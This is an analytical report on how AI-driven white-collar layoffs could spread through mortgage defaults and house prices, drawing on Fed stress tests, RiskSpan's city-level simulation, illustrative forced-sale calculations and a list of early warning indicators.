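The assumption about lending may be the most important one for home buyers. If the 32 banks' average capital ratio fell to 11.2% and they wanted to return it to 12.8% at once without raising new capital, they would have to shrink their risk-weighted assets by an eighth, or about $1.6 trillion. They probably wouldn't go that far, because the rules let them use their buffers in a crisis and their profits would rebuild the ratio in time. But a bank can start refusing mortgages well before its ratio falls to the 4.5% minimum.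 JPMorgan Chase tightened its terms within weeks of the first pandemic layoffs, when its capital ratio was far above any minimum.

The test includes one form of contagion. The Fed assumes that the biggest trading partner of each of the ten banks with large trading or custody businesses also fails. Those banks' trading and counterparty losses come to $37 billion. The test doesn't carry the effects any further, so a failed partner's other creditors don't fail in turn, and forced sales don't push mortgage bond prices below the path already in the scenario.

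### Lenders outside the test

The Fed tests only banking groups with at least $100 billion of assets. The list published by the Federal Reserve (2026) leaves out Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, smaller banks, credit unions, life insurers, private credit funds and nonbank servicers, whose most likely problem is a shortage of cash. First Republic Bank also never took the test, although it had more than $200 billion of assets when it failed, because it had no holding company for the Fed to supervise.

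Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac take a separate annual test under rules set by their regulator, the FHFA. The banks' results give a rough idea of how the two companies might fare. If they lost 1.5% of the roughly $6.8 trillion of home loans they guarantee, they would lose about $100 billion, or half of their combined net worth of $200 billion, and a 3% loss would use up all of it.

The comparison could overstate or understate Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's losses. Mortgage insurers and other investors would pay part of those losses, whereas the banks would bear nearly all of their own. But the large banks lend to many rich customers with big down payments, and a portfolio of more ordinary borrowers might lose more than 1.5%. Fannie and Freddie also do almost nothing except guarantee mortgages, while a bank can cover mortgage losses with income from cards and trading. The two companies look strong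 enough for a recession like the one in the Fed's scenario, but with far less room for error than the banks.

### A 2008-sized shock in AI-exposed cities

RiskSpan, a company that sells mortgage data and risk models to investors, ran the closest thing so far to a mortgage stress test for AI displacement. In it, Anderson and Kogler studied about 500,000 loans, worth $196 billion in April 2026. Lenders had made these loans outside the federal "qualified mortgage" rules and packaged them into private bonds. Many of the borrowers are self-employed and prove their income with bank statements, while others are landlords who qualify based on rental income. No government programme guarantees these loans, but they are only about 1.5% of American mortgage debt.

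Anderson and Kogler took the national rise in unemployment and fall in house prices from the 2008 crisis and redistributed them across metropolitan areas in proportion to each area's AI exposure. They used Brookings research for the exposure scores and did not try to forecast how many jobs AI would eliminate. In this exercise, the worst damage moves from places like Las Vegas and Phoenix, where it occurred in 2008, to Washington, San Francisco, Boston and Seattle, which had only middling losses then.

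| | Without the shock | With the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Share of loans that default | 3.6% | 7.4% |
| Share of the debt lost | 0.5% | 2.2% |

Defaults roughly double, but losses more than quadruple because lower house values also increase the loss on each default. Dividing losses by defaults suggests that the loss per default rises from roughly 14% without the shock to 30% with it. The total loss would be around $4.3 billion, which would hurt investors in the riskiest classes of these bonds but be tiny relative to the financial system.

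The default rate rises by more than 8 percentage points in the most exposed cities, compared with 2.6 points in Riverside, California. Anderson and Kogler acknowledge that the shock was largest in the most exposed cities "by construction", so the results are not evidence that AI threatens those cities. The national size of the shock was also an input. The exercise estimates how these particular loans would respond if such a shock happened.

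The breakdown by loan-to-value ratio (LTV) is more informative:

| Current LTV | Defaults without the shock | Defaults with the shock | Rise in losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% or less | 0.96% | 2.24% | 0.16 points |
| Over 80% | 5.97% | 12.62% | More than 3 points |

Defaults about double in both groups, but the extra losses are about twenty times larger in the group with little equity. This agrees with the evidence from bank records that a lack of cash can cause a default at any level of equity, while the lender's loss depends on what the house sells for. Part of the gap between the groups arises because borrowers with higher LTVs had slightly lower credit scores. A shock as large as 2008's costs these investors only 2.2% of their money because less than 5% of the debt has an LTV above 80% and about half has an LTV below 60%.

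Several assumptions could make the estimate too high or too low. Anderson and Kogler took the link between local unemployment and house prices from 2008, regardless of which caused the other. Falling house prices destroyed many jobs in that crisis, so layoffs alone might lower prices by less than the historical link implies. On the other hand, the assumed shock may be too evenly spread. Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, has an exposure score of 42.8% and Riverside just under 30%, so a proportional shock would be only about 1.4 times as large in Santa Clara as in Riverside. If a few big technology companies cut most of their staff, the difference would be much greater. Exposed workers might also become more productive and keep their jobs, as Brookings itself warns.

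Payments on landlords' loans depend on the tenant's job rather than the borrower's, so the usual link between a layoff and a missed payment may not hold. RiskSpan was preparing a new model based specifically on the performance of such loans, and expected that it might make some of the results more precise.

RiskSpan has an interest in the conclusion, since Anderson and Kogler urge investors to "act now" and offer to run the same analysis on their portfolios. But they also report a less alarming result. Bonds with more loans in AI-exposed cities did not have larger increases in their default rates, in percentage points, than other bonds, because each bond pools loans from many places and the borrowers' other characteristics mattered more. An investor or local bank that buys whole loans in one city does not have the protection of pooling loans from many places.

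### What central banks are asking about AI

Central bankers worry about AI, but mostly about dangers other than job losses. In the survey for the Fed's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, 87% of respondents named AI as a notable risk, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). They mentioned cyberattacks, the complicated financing of AI companies, and a fall in share prices if AI profits disappoint. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, added that trading models might all sell at once and that banks might not be able to tell whether a customer had authorised an AI agent to use an account. A bank could prepare for all of these risks without knowing how its jumbo borrowers would cope with losing their jobs.

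Barr discussed job losses separately in a speech at Yale on 12 November, reported in Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). Barr said there had been "relatively little displacement" so far but that the country should prepare for serious short-term disruption. Barr warned that workers would find it hard to adjust if the change came quickly, but thought the outcome also depended on whether AI companies kept competing and small businesses kept their access to the technology. Barr made no forecast and gave no unemployment path that a bank could put into its models. Fed chairman Kevin Warsh has appointed a task force on AI's possible effects on the economy. It could produce such a path, though its subject is much wider than bank losses.

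In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run AI-specific stress tests. The committee mainly had in mind a market shock caused by AI, so a test could follow its advice closely without including any unemployed homeowners. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 likewise concentrated on share prices and the debts of companies building AI. Edward Egan's work at the Bank includes estimates of British job losses ranging from zero to about 8 million. A mortgage test based on that range would also need assumptions about how fast the jobs disappear, which workers lose them and how long they stay out of work. The Bank runs its main test of bank capital every two years, so the next opportunity to include an AI scenario is in 2027.

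A reverse stress test may suit the problem better than a normal one. It starts with a given amount of damage and works back to possible causes, whereas a normal test starts with a recession and estimates the damage. In 2026 the European Central Bank used a reverse stress test for geopolitical risk, asking 110 banks which events could lower their capital ratios by 3 percentage points. The same approach would let a mortgage lender study AI displacement without forecasting it. The lender would pick a loss that would force it to stop lending, then work out how many borrowers would have to lose their incomes, for how long, and how far local house prices would have to fall to cause that loss.

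## Which speeds and patterns of job loss could start a cascade

A layoff affects house prices through several steps. The calculation below multiplies together one number for each step. It is an illustration, not a forecast, and several inputs are rough guesses.

### From five million layoffs to forced sales

Suppose AI displaces 5 million American workers and 60% of them live in mortgaged homes, the share used earlier for mid-career professionals. That is 3 million homes if no two of these workers live together. Suppose also that savings, benefits and forbearance keep each household from defaulting for ten months, and that 15% of job seekers find work each month. After ten months about 20% are still out of work, or about 600,000. If half of them can get by on a partner's pay or help from relatives, the other 300,000 or so must sell or default.

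One in ten displaced homeowners would therefore lose or give up their homes. Actual default rates among unemployed borrowers are similar. Survey data from Gerardi and colleagues implied 13%, and TBBW's *If AI Replaces White-Collar Jobs, It Will Create a Chain Reaction* cites a Philadelphia Fed study that found 8.5%, compared with 2.4% for employed borrowers. One in ten may be a little high, because people with long job searches make up a larger share of those surveyed while unemployed than of everyone laid off.

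The United States has about 56 million mortgages, judging by figures from the data company ICE in *November ICE Mortgage Monitor* (McBride, 2026). The 300,000 households are about 0.5% of that total, but home prices depend more on how many homes are for sale. Americans have bought around 4 million existing homes a year since 2023, below the historic norm of about 5.2 million, according to *US home sales slumped in October to slowest pace* (Veiga, 2026). Forced sales by these households would equal 7.5% of a year's sales at the recent pace.

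The market could probably absorb that many without a crash. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Existing home sales just hit their lowest level since 2010* that 1.59 million homes were for sale in October, enough for 5.1 months at October's sales pace. Economists usually consider about six months balanced, which leaves room for roughly 285,000 more listings. Supply had risen from 4.4 months a year earlier, yet the median price was still up 0.4%. Cash buyers, who don't need a lender, made 29% of purchases, or about 1.1 million a year at that pace.

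To estimate the fall in prices, the calculation uses the finding of Mian and colleagues that a 10% increase in supply from foreclosures lowered prices by 4 points:

first fall = (layoffs × share with mortgages × share still out of work × share who must sell or default) / yearly sales × 0.4

This gives an initial fall of 7.5% × 0.4, or 3%, which the feedback multiplier then increases. Guren and McQuade's results imply a multiplier of 1.9 for the years after 2006. It should be lower today because homeowners have more equity, and 1.1 is a reasonable guess.

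### The same layoffs in four patterns

Employers lay off all 5 million people in one year in the fast cases and over five years in the slow cases. The layoffs are either spread evenly across the country or concentrated, with a quarter of them in cities that have a tenth of the country's workers, mortgages and home sales.

Those cities would have about 400,000 home sales a year, compared with an October pace of 470,000 for the whole Northeast (Mortgage News Daily, *Existing-Home Sales Sink to Lowest Level Since 2010*, 2026). They would lose about 7% of their jobs. In the fast case, that is more than twice Washington's recent loss and a slightly faster pace than San Jose's after the dot-com crash.

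| Case | Forced sales a year | Share of normal sales | First fall in prices | Fall with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, spread out | 300,000 | 7.5% | 3.0% | 3.3% to 5.7% |
| Slow, spread out | 60,000 | 1.5% | 0.6% a year | 0.7% to 1.1% a year |
| Fast, concentrated | 75,000 | 19% | 7.5% | 8% to 14% |
| Slow, concentrated | 15,000 | 3.8% | 1.5% a year | 1.7% to 2.9% a year |

The concentrated rows cover only the hard-hit cities, and all the price falls are relative to where prices would otherwise have been. A buyer who put 20% down can no longer repay the loan by selling once prices fall 15%. No case reaches that point, though the fast, concentrated one comes close if feedback is as strong as it was after 2006.

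The calculation leaves out frightened buyers, who may matter more than forced sellers. If one in ten of the country's 4 million yearly buyers waited a year, purchases that year would fall by 400,000. Fewer houses would also be for sale, because many of these buyers already own one and would not list it while they waited, and this would soften the effect on prices.

Technology layoffs may have weakened Seattle's housing market. Pending sales there fell 15.6% in the year to July, the sharpest drop among major metropolitan areas. *Tech layoffs hit Seattle housing market* (Schlosser, 2026) links the drop to high prices and technology layoffs. By October, Seattle house prices were down 4.0% over the year, the largest fall in the ICE data, although distressed sales were only 2% of sales nationally. Mortgage rates above 7% explain some of this. Sales fell almost as much across the West, but the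 median price there didn't change, so Seattle seems to have had a local problem too.

### Longer job searches and thinner equity

The next table repeats the four cases with different job-finding rates. If 25% of those out of work find jobs each month, 6% are still out of work after ten months. At 15% a month the share is 20%, and at 5% it is 60%. The lower figure in each range assumes a multiplier of 1.1, for owners with plenty of equity. The higher figure assumes 1.9, for owners with as little equity as they had before the last crash.

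| Case | 25% find work each month | 15% find work each month | 5% find work each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, spread out | 1.0% to 1.7% | 3.3% to 5.7% | 10% to 17% |
| Slow, spread out (per year) | 0.2% to 0.3% | 0.7% to 1.1% | 2.0% to 3.4% |
| Fast, concentrated | 2.5% to 4.3% | 8% to 14% | 25% to 43% |
| Slow, concentrated (per year) | 0.5% to 0.9% | 1.7% to 2.9% | 5% to 9% |

Fast layoffs cause little damage if people are soon rehired. If 25% of unemployed people found work each month, only 90,000 households would have to sell or default. If relief also let households last 22 months without work instead of 10, fewer than 3,000 would. The layoffs of 2020 were followed by roughly this combination of quick rehiring and relief.

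Job losses are most likely to start a cascade when layoffs are fast and concentrated in certain cities, and workers take a long time to find new jobs. In that case, forced sales in the hard-hit cities would equal 56% of normal sales, and prices there would fall by at least 25%. Mian and colleagues' ratio may not hold for such a large increase in supply, but a fall of that size is possible, since prices in Las Vegas fell by more than twice as much after 2006.

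Starting equity also determines who takes the loss. If home prices fell 8% to 14%, a buyer who had put 10% down could not repay the mortgage by selling, but one who had put 20% down could. After a 25% fall, the typical Freddie Mac borrower from 2025, whose loan-to-value ratio (LTV) is 74%, could not repay by selling either. The average Freddie Mac borrower has an LTV of 53% and could still sell and repay after a fall of more than 40%.

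Slow, concentrated layoffs could hold house prices down for years without a cascade. At a job-finding rate of 15%, prices in the hard-hit cities would be 8% to 14% below their normal path after five years. If they would otherwise have risen by 3% a year, they would be about the same in dollars as at the start, or higher. Borrowers would also have time to pay down their loans. The couple who borrowed $480,000 would owe about $447,000 after five years, so they could sell and repay the loan even if the price had fallen by almost 21%, compared with 15% at the start.

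House prices can fall far over time while most owners keep their equity. In Austin, prices are 23.4% below their recent peak, but they fell 2.4% in the latest year, and 8.4% of mortgages are underwater. After the oil price collapse of the mid-2010s, house prices in Houston, Oklahoma City and Calgary fell by 5% to 15%, according to Anderson and Kogler. These regional slumps were fairly mild, and none set off a national crisis.

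Slow displacement can also be dangerous if displaced workers struggle to find new jobs. If only 5% of job seekers in the hard-hit cities found work each month, home prices could be 15% below their normal path within two to three years. The economist Murat Tasci warned in Fortune (2025) that the next recovery could be weak for knowledge workers, as earlier ones were for people in routine jobs. Knowledge workers make up nearly 45% of American employment, up from 30% in the early 1980s.

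### The inputs that change the answer most

This table takes the fast, spread-out case, where the first fall is 3.0%, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Favourable value | First fall | Unfavourable value | First fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly job-finding rate | 25% | 0.9% | 5% | 9.0% |
| Time covered by savings and relief | 22 months | 0.4% | 5 months | 6.6% |
| Displaced workers in mortgaged homes | 10% | 0.5% | 70% | 3.5% |
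| Those still out of work who must sell or default | 25% | 1.5% | 75% | 4.5% |
| Price fall from 10% more supply | 1 point | 0.8% | 4 points | 3.0% |
| Normal yearly sales | 5.2 million | 2.3% | 3.75 million | 3.2% |

The job-finding rate and the time covered by savings and relief matter most, because their effects compound every month. The same 5 million layoffs would force a few hundred households nationwide to sell or default if all the values were favourable, but would cause a first fall in house prices of about 22% if all were unfavourable. A forecast of how many jobs AI will eliminate is therefore little help on its own in predicting what will happen to mortgages.

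The price response is probably the weakest input, because Mian and colleagues estimated it from foreclosures. When listings rose recently in Washington, prices fell much less than their ratio would imply.

Some of the inputs could also worsen at the same time. Carbonaro notes that the richest tenth of American households own about 88% of shares and mutual funds. If a technology worker's ten months of savings were all in Meta shares, that autumn's 24% fall would have reduced them to 7.6 months' worth. The chance of still being out of work when the money ran out would rise from 20% to 29%.

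### Renters, clerks, professionals and couples

The same formula can compare groups of workers. The table shows how many of every 100,000 laid-off workers in each group would have to sell their homes or default, given the values assumed for that group.

| Group | In mortgaged homes | Savings and relief last | Must sell or default if still out of work | Forced sales at 15% job-finding | Forced sales at 5% job-finding |
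|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in their early twenties | 10% | 5 months | 50% | 2,200 | 3,900 |
| Clerical workers | 50% | 5 months | 25% | 5,500 | 9,600 |
| Mid-career professionals | 60% | 10 months | 50% | 6,000 | 18,000 |

Job losses among young renters put the fewest mortgages at risk, even if young renters lose the most work. In *Displacement Is Endogenous*, Fofanah (2026) simulated a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When AI cost 70% of a human wage, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points, and layoffs accounted for more of the lost jobs than reduced hiring did. When AI cost as much as a person, unemployment rose by 9.2 points with no layoffs, because firms hired fewer people. The simulation is small and stylised, but it shows how a larger rise in unemployment could threaten fewer existing mortgages if it comes from reduced hiring.

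When young people can't find work, fewer of them buy homes, but only after a long delay. Lichtenberg reports that the median first-time buyer is now 40. A graduate who can't find a job at 23 would probably not have bought a house for many years anyway, so the first effect is more likely to be on rents.

Clerical workers often have a partner's wage to help with the mortgage, so the table assumes that only a quarter of those still out of work must sell or default. But a clerk with a new FHA loan and the minimum down payment can default even if house prices don't fall. New work may also be hard to find. Mortgage Professional's *AI is coming for loan officers. Some will adapt. Many will not* cites Brookings research that counted 6.1 million workers with high AI exposure and little capacity to adapt, about 86% of them women.

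Forced sales by professionals would involve more debt than those by clerical workers. If the average loans were $700,000 and $250,000 respectively, the totals at a 15% job-finding rate would be about $4.2 billion and $1.4 billion. Professionals would also suffer most if their occupation shrank permanently, because their forced sales triple between the last two columns of the table.

Lenders may be looking for this risk among the wrong borrowers. Hurlin and Pérignon, two finance researchers in France, describe a "Safe-Tail Paradox" in which the borrowers that banks' scoring models rate as safest are also the most exposed to losing income because of AI. Stable jobs and high pay have long predicted low default rates, and people who have them also tend to be more exposed to AI. Regulators require banks to hold the least capital against loans to these borrowers. However, the finding concerns exposure,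 and few of these borrowers have lost their jobs so far.

Couples who work in the same industry are also more likely to lose both incomes. Suppose one technology worker in ten loses a job in a year, compared with one worker in a hundred elsewhere. If layoffs are random, both partners lose their jobs in 1% of couples who both work in technology, but in only 0.1% of couples with one partner in another industry. The gap is wider if both partners work for the same company, because they would both lose their jobs if it closed.

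When both incomes stop, savings run out sooner, after six and a half months instead of ten in the earlier example. By then, at a 15% monthly job-finding rate, a couple who can pay the mortgage from one salary has a 12% chance of being unable to pay, which is the chance that neither partner has found work. A couple who needs both salaries has a 57% chance, because they can't pay if either partner is still looking. A lender that counted both salaries when it approved the loan may have treated the second one as protection.

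### Thresholds in mortgage data

The calculation assumes most relationships are linear, but borrowers don't behave that way. In *Deep Learning for Mortgage Risk*, Sirignano, Sadhwani and Giesecke (2016) trained a neural network, which learns the shape of each relationship from the data, on records of more than 120 million American mortgages from 1995 to 2014. State unemployment explained borrowers' behaviour better than any other variable, including loan-to-value ratio and credit score, even though the model also included recent foreclosures in each ZIP code.

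Higher unemployment raised delinquency most where house prices had risen little since the borrower took out the loan. The difference in delinquency between high and low unemployment shrank as prices rose, and disappeared once they had doubled. This supports the calculation's assumption that feedback is weak when owners have plenty of equity. It fits less well with Ganong and Noel's finding that most defaults by underwater borrowers would have happened even with equity. The two findings may both be true, because an owner whose house has doubled in value usually has an old loan with a small payment, which is easier to cover after losing a job.

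Sirignano and colleagues also estimated how often borrowers paid off their loans early, usually by selling or refinancing. As state unemployment rose from 7% to 11%, early repayment dropped substantially among borrowers with credit scores of 630 but hardly changed among those with scores of 730. In the fast, concentrated case, unemployment in the hard-hit cities would be about 7.5% after a year if the job-finding rate were 15%, and 9.5% if it were 5%. If the past is a guide, prime borrowers as a group could still pay off their loans early at those unemployment rates. But most prime borrowers in the data had kept their jobs, so the result is weaker evidence about those who had lost theirs.

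Loan size relative to income has thresholds too. *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk* (2024) found that the chance of default rose steadily as a borrower's original debt-to-income ratio went from 20% to 50%, but barely changed outside that range. Halving the example couple's income would double their payment to 38% of it. If a pay cut affects borrowers as a high starting ratio does, that first cut would cause much of the increase in their default risk, and a further cut would add less than the rise in the ratio suggests. This assumption is doubtful, because a borrower who chose a 50% ratio has planned for it, unlike one whose pay is cut.

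Natural disasters offer an analogy for regional job losses. *State Space Modeling of Mortgage Default Rates under Natural Hazard Shocks* (2025) found no clear link between disaster losses and mortgage defaults in Texas and Louisiana until the losses exceeded $10 billion. Above that, default rates changed about three times as much as after smaller disasters. The choice of $10 billion was partly subjective, and insurance and federal aid make disasters different from layoffs. Still, it would be risky to conclude from a few harmless rounds of layoffs that a much larger one would be harmless too.

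The flood simulation by Valle and colleagues has an even sharper threshold. In runs without floods, large cascades accounted for 8% of foreclosures when each foreclosure lowered nearby property values by 12.5%, and 77% when each lowered them by 20%. American cities are probably well below this threshold, so the simulation is better evidence that thresholds can be sharp than of where they lie.

In late 2026, 362,000 Americans were underwater on their mortgages and at least three payments behind, according to McBride. This is the most direct count of borrowers with both an equity problem and a cash problem. It was up from 208,000 a year earlier, the highest since 2018, and equal to about 0.65% of mortgages. The fast, spread-out case would put 300,000 households in serious trouble, but far fewer of them would be underwater.

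### Early signs and their delays

The links should take effect in a rough order, with mortgage delinquency coming late. The delays in the third column are estimates based on the examples above. Publication delays vary slightly from month to month.

| Link | What to watch | When it would move | Publication delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | New unemployment claims by state | Within weeks | About 5 days |
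| Long job searches | Job-finding rate of graduates | 3 to 6 months after layoffs begin | About a week |
| Investors' fears | Prices of private mortgage bonds | Possibly before most layoffs | None |
| Missing buyers | Pending sales and cuts in asking prices, by city | 1 to 3 months | About 10 days |
| Falling prices | Repeat-sale price indexes, by city | 3 to 12 months | 1 to 8 weeks |
| Lack of cash | Payments 30 days late | 1 to 12 months | About 4 weeks |
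| Lack of cash and equity | Underwater borrowers at least three payments behind | 6 to 18 months | About 6 weeks |
| Tighter credit | The Federal Reserve's survey of bank lending | Before or soon after lenders' losses | About a month, each quarter |
| Forced sales | Foreclosure sales and the distressed share of home sales | 1 to 3 years | 2 to 4 weeks |

City figures are more useful than national ones. Anderson and Kogler point out that national house prices gave no warning of the slumps in oil cities or Detroit. They recommend watching local unemployment, labour-force participation and the mix of occupations, all of which change before delinquency does. The property data firm ATTOM already combines unemployment with foreclosures, underwater loans and affordability for 580 counties, according to HousingWire's *Florida, California counties top list of high-risk housing markets* (2026). But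 ATTOM published its first-quarter figures in June, which is a long delay if job losses are rapid.

Housing data can also look alarming for reasons other than job loss. In the four weeks to 20 September 2026, 21% of American sellers cut their asking prices, a record for the time of year, according to *Price-Drop Rate Ticks Up to Record September Rate Amid Strong Buyer's Market* (Anderson, 2026). Mortgage rates climbed above 7% that month, which could explain the cuts without layoffs. ICE's *First Look at January 2026 Mortgage Data* (2026) linked a jump in serious delinquencies to FHA loans after changes in the rules for helping borrowers. By June, new FHA defaults were 15% lower than a year earlier, according to REI INK, while the share of all mortgages in foreclosure had reached a six-year high of 0.53%. Foreclosure sales were still 46% below their pre-pandemic level.

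AI displacement would be clearer if several indicators moved in the expected order in the same cities. Unemployment claims from professionals would rise, job searches would lengthen, pending home sales would fall, and then people with high credit scores would miss payments on recent loans. Seattle has had layoffs, lost home sales and a modest fall in prices. The next figure to check there is how many recent prime borrowers are 30 days late, because their savings may not last much longer than the delay in publishing the data.
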